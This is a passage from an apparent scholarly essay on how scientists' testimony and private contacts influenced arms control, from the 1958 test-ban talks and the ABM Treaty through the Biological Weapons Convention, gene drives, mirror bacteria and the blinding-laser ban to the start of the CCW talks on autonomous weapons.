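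The experts did not say how many visits would be enough, and they could not have worked it out from seismology alone. Suppose that instruments record 60 suspicious events in a year, of which ten are secret tests and the rest are earthquakes. If inspectors choose sites at random, they have a 43% chance of catching at least one test with three visits and a 74% chance with seven. Whether 43% is enough depends on how much a government fears being cheated and how much it fears spies posing as inspectors.

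The conference still had a traceable effect. On 22 August, the day after it closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. From November 1958, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium for almost three years. Eisenhower was also under other pressure. In January the chemist Linus Pauling had given the UN a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists, and in March the Soviet Union had announced that it was suspending its own tests. These pressures help explain why Eisenhower wanted a way to stop testing, and the experts gave him one that he could defend to opponents at home who said that Moscow would cheat.

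The technical agreement did not last. In January 1959 the United States announced that underground explosions the previous autumn had been harder to identify than the experts expected, so the network would miss larger tests. American scientists also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. Soviet scientists disputed the new findings, and by December Eisenhower was complaining publicly about "politically guided" Soviet experts. Governments had chosen these scientists and could restrict what they conceded, which became obvious once new evidence favoured one side.

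In November 1958, experts from ten countries met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The format was almost the same as that of the Geneva conference that summer, but this time the governments had not agreed on which question the experts should address. Western delegates wanted to study inspection methods, while Soviet delegates wanted to discuss removing forces from Europe, and the meeting ended in December without agreement. The Norwegian scholar Johan Holst, in a passage that Adler cites, observed that Westerners often expected that they "should be able to convince the Easterners by logical argument".

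Pugwash had its clearest influence on the test ban in September 1962. At an unofficial conference in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that could record earthquakes on a country's territory without foreign staff. By December the Soviet government had adopted the idea, and Khrushchev offered Kennedy three such stations along with two or three inspections a year. But Soviet officials may have approved the idea before the conference and used the scientists to find out how Americans would react.

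Informal contacts could also mislead. Khrushchev believed that American representatives had told his officials the United States would accept three or four inspections. The American negotiator Arthur Dean denied having said so, and the official American demand never fell below seven. Khrushchev complained that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and that the Americans had then asked for more.

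In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests, which removed the need for inspections. Khrushchev had rejected a ban limited to the atmosphere when Eisenhower offered one in April 1959, so new scientific knowledge can't explain why it became acceptable four years later. A better explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev. Khrushchev's relations with China had also worsened, which gave him more reason to seek an understanding with Washington.

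Public fear of fallout best explains the terms of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Most of the scientists who campaigned for a test ban wanted to stop the development of new weapons, which required a ban on all tests. The treaty banned the atmospheric tests that put radioactive material into children's milk, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out most of their nuclear tests after signing it. Scientists had helped create the fear by measuring fallout and publicising its dangers, so their public appeals may have influenced the treaty more than is apparent from diplomatic records.

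### Limits on missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the most famous claimed success for scientists' private diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deploy no more than two defensive sites each, with 100 interceptor missiles per site, deliberately leaving almost all their cities open to nuclear attack.

The argument for limiting missile defences was far from obvious. A government that wants 300 warheads to reach their targets needs 300 if its rival has no defences, but 600 if the rival can stop half of them. Each side's defences give the other a reason to build more missiles. In a crisis, a government might also strike first if it thought its defences could cope with the weakened retaliation. Adler cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's finding that most senior American officers thought such theories "odd", because they implied that the country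 should perhaps not defend its own cities.

In Adler's account, a group of American strategists and scientists developed this reasoning, the US government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. He describes the process as a kind of evolution, in which governments select and keep some ideas while others disappear. Some members of the group had changed their minds in response to evidence. Wiesner, for example, directed the staff of a 1957 government study of how to protect Americans in a nuclear war, which convinced him that such protection was not feasible.

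American scientists began making the case against missile defences to Soviet colleagues years before their governments negotiated. Von Hippel describes conversations in 1964 in which the Americans argued that these defences would fail against a determined opponent and stimulate an arms race, and proposed a treaty to limit them. One of the Soviet participants was Lev Artsimovich, who led his country's research on nuclear fusion and had access to senior officials.

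Soviet leaders were not yet convinced. When President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin replied that defence was moral and attack immoral. A month later the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, sent the leadership a secret letter urging it to accept the American proposal. In 1968 Moscow agreed to talks. When they opened in November 1969, the chief Soviet delegate acknowledged that defences could stimulate the arms race and be destabilising. The Soviet position had shifted substantially in the direction that scientists on both sides had recommended.

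This sequence has two gaps. McNamara had made the argument directly to Kosygin, so the idea could have reached Soviet leaders without scientists. Diplomats can also repeat an opponent's reasoning because it helps them get a deal they want for other reasons. Closing these gaps would require evidence of what Soviet leaders thought in private.

Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), looked for that evidence in Russian archives and in interviews with Russian and Western participants. He concludes that activists and scientists working across borders at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy by supplying a closed society with information and ideas, which encouraged moderate over hard-line responses. On missile defence, he traces how the belief that defences could speed up the arms race spread and led to the treaty. His evidence is better than most, but the archives did not settle everything.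 He remarked that they held less than one might hope, according to conversation notes in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

Soviet scientists also gave American physicists credit. In the 1980s a committee of them wrote to the Federation of American Scientists, which von Hippel chaired. According to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers*, the committee recalled that Americans had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defences would be futile and counterproductive. This is more believable than an American claim of success, because people rarely say that foreigners changed their minds. But the committee was asking for renewed cooperation, so it had a reason to be generous. It was also describing what persuaded physicists, and the Politburo may have been persuaded by something else.

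Sceptics think cost and parity are enough to explain the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and performed poorly, and adding warheads was cheaper than adding interceptors. By 1969 the Soviet Union had also nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders could now freeze the competition without accepting inferiority, and they had good reason to fear a race in defensive technology, where the Americans were ahead. The Nixon administration's defence plan survived in the Senate by a single vote in August 1969, after scientists had testified against it and residents had protested near proposed sites. Both governments therefore gave up little by agreeing to a limit.

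Much of the sceptics' argument is convincing, especially about timing. Parity explains why Moscow was ready to negotiate in 1969 and not in 1964. Their account explains less well why Soviet officials stopped treating defence as harmless, since Kosygin already knew what the Moscow system cost when he justified it. The sceptics' cost argument also overlaps with the scientists' own, because American physicists had been telling their Soviet colleagues that attackers could cheaply overwhelm a defence.

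Another explanation is compatible with both accounts. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) presents the ABM Treaty as serving three aims at once: disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. If the treaty needed the supporters of all three aims, the scientists' case for stability may have been necessary but not sufficient. Adler's claim that experts shaped American policy is therefore easier to accept than the stronger claim that scientists' meetings changed the Soviet decision.

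Contacts between scientists produced more distinctive results in the 1980s. After President Reagan announced his plan for space-based missile defences in 1983, Soviet scientists led by Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev advised against copying it. They recommended much cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US Scientists Helped End the Cold War*. Their recommendation was also the least expensive option, so it is a poor test of their influence.

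Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet nuclear testing in July 1985 and maintained it for about a year and a half while the United States continued to test. In 1986 the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, arranged for American scientists to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, although Moscow had resisted foreign monitoring for decades. The Soviet Union made both changes without any promise from the United States in return. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review that shares its title with Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) credits individuals and international groups with at least part of the testing halt. Abrams had helped to found one of those groups, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and to look more peaceful than Reagan, and he resumed testing in 1987.

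### Survivors and the 2017 ban

The most recent campaign relied much more on open testimony. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014. Scientists described the risks of famine and accidental war, relief organisations explained that they could not help after a nuclear attack, and survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests spoke about what had happened to them.

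After the last conference, in Vienna in December 2014, Austria launched what became the Humanitarian Pledge. According to Fihn's *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties* (2022), governments that endorsed it called for measures "to fill the legal gap" on prohibiting nuclear weapons. The General Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiations, and 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use the weapons. The preamble uses the survivors' Japanese name, *hibakusha*, and the treaty requires its members to help victims.

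At a 2022 event described by Human Rights Now, a speaker from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) linked the treaty directly to the arguments that states had heard at the conferences. The timing and wording are consistent with this link, but many of the governments had wanted nuclear disarmament for decades and were frustrated that existing negotiations had stalled. Austria had probably prepared its pledge before the Vienna meeting began, since hosts seldom write such a text in two days. The testimony may have done less to change these governments' aims than to convince them that a ban without the nuclear powers was worth having.

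These states also gave up little by joining, so C in the threshold rule was close to zero. Nearly all had already promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and many belonged to regional zones that banned the weapons altogether.

Countries that depend on nuclear weapons would give up much more by joining the nuclear weapons ban treaty, and none of them has joined. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists as absent all nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) and allies under American nuclear protection. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that a German official told the treaty's first meeting in 2022 that joining "would collide with our membership in NATO". He did not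 dispute the harm that nuclear weapons do.

Japan is the strongest evidence that better testimony would not be enough to change policy. Its government has heard from survivors for longer than any other. Nihon Hidankyo, the survivors' organisation, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, and the government faced strong pressure at home to observe the treaty's next meeting but, according to the Arms Control Association, did not attend. Japan relies on American nuclear weapons for protection against neighbours that have their own.

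Membership has grown slowly. In September 2025, 99 states had signed or joined the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). When the first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, there were 101, made up of 75 full members and 26 further signatories, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats* (2026). That is well above the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread quickly, yet only two states were added in 14 months. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) finds that the treaty fell behind earlier treaties on weapons of mass destruction about three and a half years after it opened for signature. It still lacks the critical states that Finnemore and Sikkink also thought necessary.

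Survivors addressed the review conference too. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the United States bombed Hiroshima, described the deaths of her sister and her sister's four-year-old child. On 4 December the members adopted a declaration in which they attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also took nine decisions by consensus and agreed to create an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. They postponed a decision on a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), so it is unclear who will pay for long-term help.

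The mechanism is probably the best evidence that survivors' testimony has affected more than wording. Few others had pressed governments for this kind of help, and traditional arms control treaties did not provide it. The nuclear powers, however, are moving away from limits on the weapons themselves. The General Assembly's president told the conference that he expected the world's stock of more than 12,000 warheads to grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons had expired in February.

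### Why private influence is easier to trace

Private contact leaves better evidence than public testimony, which makes the difference in their influence look larger than it is. A secret letter has a date, an author and a named recipient, so a historian can check what the recipient decided next. A public appeal may slightly influence millions of people, few of whom record why their views changed. Fear of fallout probably did more to bring about the 1963 test ban treaty than any scientists' conference, but nobody can say how much Pauling's petition, the exposure of Japanese fishermen and reports of radioactive milk each contributed to that fear.

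Private contacts that led nowhere are easy to forget, but Andrei Sakharov's failures are on record. He had better access to Soviet leaders than any foreign visitor. In 1958 he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, to ask Khrushchev to cancel a series of tests, but Khrushchev refused. In 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note against resuming tests. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of colleagues for meddling in politics, and the tests went ahead.

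Sakharov tried again in 1962. According to his memoirs, he recommended to the minister in charge of the nuclear programme a ban that left out underground tests; the minister passed the idea on and later told him the leadership was interested. Khrushchev accepted such a ban in the summer of 1963, but he had known of the option since Eisenhower offered it in 1959, so Sakharov can at most have revived it. Sakharov's access was much the same on all three occasions, but by 1963 Khrushchev had been through the Cuban crisis and had his own reasons to want an agreement.

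## Biologists, biological weapons and genetic engineering

Like Sakharov, the Harvard molecular biologist Matthew Meselson had private access to people in power, but he got better results. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and governments signed a treaty banning them in 1972. This is probably the strongest claimed success for scientists in arms control.

### Persuasion in Washington

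Meselson spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled touring Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre. His guide showed him a building for producing anthrax spores and said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought their low cost was the reason the United States should not want them. It could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a cheap way to kill on the same scale would mainly help its weaker rivals.

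The argument appealed to American self-interest and did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. Meselson wrote papers on it for several years with little result. Then Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Meselson and Kissinger met by chance at Boston airport before Nixon took office. Kissinger asked what he should do about the subject, and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

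In official files, more of the credit goes to the Pentagon. According to the document summaries in the US State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the weapons programmes in 1969. Laird also told his staff that the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, should be dropped because it lumped two separate programmes together. The first decision in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) was to stop using that term, so on this point at least, the wording followed Laird.

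The government was also under public pressure. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes a 1967 petition from thousands of scientists, anger over the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and a Senate committee's 1969 vote to cut all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. Renouncing biological weapons answered some of these critics without affecting the use of herbicides. Wright considers the precise reasons for Nixon's decision obscure. She thinks the argument about cheap weapons may have been decisive, but she attributes it to people other than Meselson, including Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, so Meselson was not the only person who could have brought it to the White House.

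Sceptics say that Nixon gave up something his generals did not need. Wright lists doubts about the weapons' military usefulness among the likely reasons for the decision, and the official explanation was that their effects were unpredictable. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* disputes that explanation, because American field trials had shown that the weapons were fairly predictable. But even a reliable weapon can add little to the power of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. Meselson's argument depended on the weapons working, since nobody would have to worry about poor countries acquiring useless ones. C, what the United States would lose by giving them up, was low whether or not they were predictable. The scientists probably helped officials to see this, and to recognise that the weapons' spread was a danger to their own country.

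Meselson's influence is easier to trace in the decision on toxins three months later. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, though chemists can make some of them too. Nixon's November statement had not mentioned them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them as weapons, and the State Department wanted to renounce them. Kissinger recommended renouncing toxins made by organisms and allowing those made by chemists. Meselson wrote a paper in favour of renouncing them all. He told Statecraft that on the evening of the decision Kissinger telephoned a mutual friend looking for a copy, then called again later that night to say that they had found it and that Nixon had chosen to renounce all toxins.

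Nixon rejected his own adviser's compromise and adopted an outsider's position, which is good evidence of influence. But the State Department had recommended the same thing, members of Congress had complained about the omission, and the story rests largely on Meselson's memory of what others told him. Kissinger later told Meselson that only one section of the paper had mattered to Nixon, the one on "the authority and credibility of the president". Its main point came from a newspaper, which had asked in an editorial how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. The technical material on artillery shells and absorption through the skin apparently made no difference.

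None of this was testimony as defined here, because Meselson was advising his own government in private. He also wrote to the UN's disarmament staff in January 1969, giving them the names of competent microbiologists and epidemiologists, according to the Meselson Archive. In July the Secretary-General published an expert report on chemical and biological weapons, and that summer Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Both may have helped the cause in Washington, but Laird had asked for his review before either appeared.

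### A geneticist addresses the treaty talks

The United States had changed its policy before a leading biologist spoke at the disarmament conference in Geneva. The remaining dispute was over whether to ban biological and chemical weapons in the same treaty. The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned countries wanted to, while the American and British governments wanted a treaty on biological weapons first.

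On 5 August 1970 the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, addressed the delegates. In the text that the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament (1970) circulated, he predicted that scientists would synthesise small viruses within a decade, and warned that they could design infectious agents against which there was no credible defence. He described the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's population. He also argued that no country yet seemed to depend on biological weapons for its security, so governments could give them up more easily before their armed forces learned to rely on them.

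Lederberg was hardly neutral on the question that divided the conference. That February, Lederberg (1970) had written to Nixon of his "enthusiastic concurrence" with the plan for a separate treaty. The American arms control agency then invited him to Geneva. He advised the agency during the talks, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Science and the Public Interest*. His papers include *Possible Comments on BW* (1970), a note from the month before the speech that sets out answers to Soviet and non-aligned arguments. Its unnamed author suggested that he mention the Black Death, the Marburg virus and recent advances in genetics, and he mentioned all three. Lederberg had been writing about these dangers in a newspaper column for years, so the suggestions may have come from his own work. Either way, the United States had found an expert who sincerely agreed with it, which Boswell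 calls substantiating use.

Thirty years later, in *Transcript of an Interview* (Lederberg and Wolfe, 2000), Lederberg recalled diplomats telling him that his horrifying picture had "helped beat us into shape". This is the best evidence that the speech mattered, but it is a compliment from an anniversary event, reported by Lederberg himself. The decisive change came in the spring of 1971, when the Soviet Union dropped its demand for a combined treaty and proposed one on biological weapons only. Wright suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have played an important part, because it signalled that the Americans were serious. No known Soviet document connects the change to Lederberg.

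The talks then moved quickly. The two superpowers presented a joint draft that August. NZPA-Reuter's *Germ warfare pact nearer* reported that some delegates considered it the conference's first "true" disarmament measure, since it would require governments to destroy weapons they already had. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons but has no system of inspections.

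### What the signatories did

The United States destroyed its stockpile over the three years after Nixon's announcement, before the treaty took effect. Officials disobeyed the president's order at least once. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that some at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin. Still, a major power had closed a working weapons programme while its rival remained free to continue. Realists can reply that the United States kept its nuclear weapons, which mattered far more.

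In 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders secretly ordered a large expansion of their biological weapons programme, much of it run through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on making anthrax, plague and smallpox into better weapons, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who had worked on the treaty, later recalled that the military saw no harm in signing because, without international controls, nobody would know what it was doing.

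Soviet leaders were listening to scientists too. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes how Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biochemist, argued that the new genetics could produce much better weapons. Lederberg had made almost the same forecast in Geneva as a reason to ban biological weapons. Nothing indicates that his speech gave Ovchinnikov the idea, which any good biologist could have got from the journals. But a warning that a technology will be powerful can also make a government want it, particularly a government that suspects its rivals of cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation.

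Outside experts also struggled to discover the violation. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson thought this plausible after discussing the outbreak with doctors in Moscow in 1986. He could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team mapped where the victims had been and where the wind had blown, and in 1994 published strong evidence that the spores had escaped from a military laboratory. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had admitted a military cause.

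### The experts who agreed on verification

These suspicions made many governments want a way to check compliance. In September 1991 they asked a group of governmental experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993. Its members, like the seismologists at the 1958 test-ban talks, came from governments, so strictly speaking they were not giving testimony. But their work is a good test of whether technical agreement leads to political agreement.

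The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) identified 21 potential measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as monitoring scientific publications, requiring governments to declare certain facilities, and watching sites by satellite. Others required inspectors to enter a site, where they could interview staff, audit records or take samples. The experts assessed each measure against six criteria, including whether it could distinguish banned from permitted activity, what it would cost, and whether it would expose commercial secrets. They concluded that the measures could be useful to varying degrees, but that none would be conclusive alone and some would work better in combination.

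A hypothetical example shows why this conclusion was true but did not settle the matter. Suppose that 2 of 1,000 laboratories and factories are secretly making weapons, and that an inspection flags 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. On average, it would flag about 2 guilty sites and 50 innocent ones, so only about 3.5% of the flagged sites would be guilty. If a second, independent measure were equally accurate, about 39% of the sites flagged by both would be guilty. That is a great improvement, but most of those sites would still be innocent. Real measures are also not fully independent, because a vaccine factory with large fermenters may look suspicious on all of them.

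Supporters could cite the increase from 3.5% to 39%, and opponents could cite the 61% of accusations that would be wrong. Governments had to decide for themselves which mattered more, as they did with inspections for a test ban.

Their report changed the agenda. They adopted it by consensus, and according to the BWC Special Conference, a majority of the treaty's members then asked for a meeting to consider it. That meeting, in 1994, set up negotiations open to all members. The mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was to draft proposals for inclusion, "as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument". It called for measures that were reliable, cost-effective and as unintrusive as possible. Measures that intrude very little are usually not very reliable, so the wording governments agreed on left their main dispute open.

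The negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001. By the end they had a draft protocol of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American representative, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not support it. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the US delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

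Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association for the protocol's collapse. He told Statecraft that the association had opposed visits to factories without consulting the companies' chief executives, and that Roy Vagelos of Merck later told him, "We would welcome verification!" Vagelos reasoned that a drug's price depends little on how the factory makes it, so a visit would reveal few valuable secrets, although he would not have allowed visits to his research laboratories. If he was typical, better testimony from industry might have made the protocol seem less risky to companies. But he was one executive, he had retired from Merck in 1994, and he spoke to Meselson after the United States had withdrawn.

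The deeper reason is probably that American officials had never accepted that the treaty could be verified. They already doubted it in 1991, when they agreed to a technical study instead of negotiations, and VEREX had not changed their view. The United States also had biodefence projects it did not want inspectors to see. It was not the only obstacle. Iran, China and others wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused. By Betsill and Corell's standard, the experts had moderate influence, because they affected the negotiations but not the outcome.

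### The convention in 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) lists seven topics in its mandate, including scientific developments and international assistance. The group made only modest progress in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), but it did better in August, by which time delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text.

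CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group had five working days left before its mandate expired. The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules them for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The percentage is less reassuring than it looks, because negotiators usually leave the hardest passages until last and any member can block the result.

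Even a complete agreement would not create inspections, because the August draft's passages on verification only set out what future discussions might cover. The more immediate gain would be two permanent mechanisms, one for international assistance and one for reviewing science and technology. Under the second, experts could advise members regularly instead of waiting for an invitation. That would fill an obvious gap, but a lack of scientific advice was not why the United States rejected the 2001 protocol.

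### Cloning and gene drives

Human cloning should have been an easier subject. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, hardly any government wanted to allow the birth of a cloned child. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty banning this in 2001, and a General Assembly committee heard from scientists and ethicists the following year. In 2003 more than 60 national science academies supported such a ban but asked governments to exempt the cloning of embryos for medical research.

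The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, because research cloning destroys embryos. Britain and others refused to give up the research. In November 2003 the committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and governments never wrote the treaty. In March 2005 the Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The declaration called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". Britain voted against it and continued to permit the research.

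The scientists and nearly every government present agreed that reproductive cloning was dangerous. This agreement was not enough, because the two sides of the debate disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, on which biologists have no special authority. The majority chose wording that went against the academies' advice.

Experts and campaigners had more visible effects on wording in the debate over gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use gene drives to suppress the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. In 2016 more than 160 organisations asked the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty, for a moratorium on releasing gene drives. Scientists and several African governments argued that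 a moratorium would block a promising way to save lives.

A July 2018 draft included a request that governments refrain from releases, in the square brackets that negotiators use for disputed text. Members left this request out of the decision they adopted in Egypt that November. They asked governments to take a precautionary approach and to consider a release only after a scientifically sound assessment of that case, with measures in place to manage the risks. They also said that governments should, where appropriate, seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

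Both sides claimed success with some grounds. The campaigners had helped to put consent and precaution into the text, and the researchers had kept the ban out. The drafts make this change of wording unusually easy to follow, but they do not show how much of it was due to the experts and how much to the African governments, which had their own reason to want a remedy for malaria. An effect on conduct is even harder to find, because the decision is not binding, no one was ready to release a gene drive in 2018, and the United States, where much of the research takes place, is not a party to the convention.

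### Mirror bacteria and the example of Asilomar

The most recent warning from biologists came in December 2024, when 38 scientists wrote in *Science* about the risks of building mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. The scientists warned that a bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They thought building one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

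The warning was more credible than most because some of the scientists who wrote it were giving up their own research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

The response so far has been mostly advice and discussion. In 2025 a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the British government's science office published a briefing on the subject. Scientists have also raised it with delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention at side events. None of these steps binds a government. But scientists have about as good a chance of influencing governments here as they ever get, because no army or industry yet depends on mirror bacteria and an accident could harm every country. If governments do not act, it will be hard to attribute that to what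 they would have to give up.

In February 2025 biologists discussed mirror life at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, fifty years after a famous meeting there on genetic engineering. By 1974 scientists had learned to combine DNA from different species, and that July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until they understood the risks. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar the following February, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists should not yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

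The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe.

People who want restraint in AI often cite Asilomar as a model, and in 2017 AI researchers met there to agree on a set of principles. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when they are few, know each other and depend on the same funders, but it is weak evidence about testimony to states. Most of the people Berg had to persuade were fellow biologists, who could choose not to do an experiment, and no government had to trust a rival. The scientists also had a selfish reason to act, because they feared that Congress would otherwise write stricter rules.

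The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting did not address the issue on which states would have been least willing to accept limits. Soviet biologists attended and discussed safety with their Western colleagues while their government was secretly expanding Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme. The guidelines did not cover such programmes, and even in the United States private companies followed them only voluntarily. Public funders could not enforce an agreement among AI researchers by withholding grants, because the most advanced AI systems are now built by companies with their own money.

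## Expert testimony in the talks on autonomous weapons

Agencies that fund research can restrain scientists but not armies, so limits on armies have to come from states. States have once used the CCW to ban a weapon before any army had used it widely. Experts played a large part in that ban, and some of the same organisations have since sought a similar one on autonomous weapons.

### The ban on blinding lasers

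In October 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had begun making the case against these weapons in 1989, and by 1991 it had held four meetings of eye doctors, psychologists, laser specialists, military officers and lawyers. Some worked for governments but attended in a personal capacity.

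The doctors explained that a beam too weak to burn skin could destroy sight, because the eye concentrates light roughly 100,000 times on the retina. The damage is immediate and surgeons cannot repair it. Many lasers work in the near-infrared, which people cannot see, so a victim would have no reason to look away.

Sceptics asked why it was worse to blind a soldier than to kill him, which the laws of war allow. The reply was that bullets and shells kill perhaps a quarter of the people they hit, and many of the survivors recover. A blinding laser would permanently disable nearly everyone it hit, so far more soldiers would go home disabled if armies added it to their other weapons.

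This did not persuade the US government, whose army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon still opposed a ban in early 1995. That year a Chinese company advertised a blinding laser at arms fairs, Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes, and members of Congress objected to the programmes. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. Six weeks later the CCW adopted its protocol, and the army cancelled its rifle laser.

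The protocol was closer to Perry's position than to that of the Red Cross, which had wanted to ban deliberate blinding as a method of war. It covers only weapons specifically designed to blind. It exempts the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs, even if one of them blinds somebody by accident. The experts probably deserve most of the credit for getting the subject discussed, since few other people were thinking about it. But the United States, whose consent mattered most, decided how far the ban would go.

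Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. No army depended on them, and soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, so C in the threshold rule was small. L was large for the United States, because if the weapons spread, a cheap laser could blind its expensively trained pilots. The experts were lucky in their timing too, because France had requested the 1995 conference to deal with landmines, and Sweden and others added lasers to the agenda.

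### How autonomous weapons reached the CCW

In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, told the General Assembly that governments were neglecting the rise of robotic weapons, and proposed that the UN convene an expert group. Governments did little in response. In May 2013 his successor, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council that called on every state to suspend the testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold an expert meeting on autonomous weapons the following spring.

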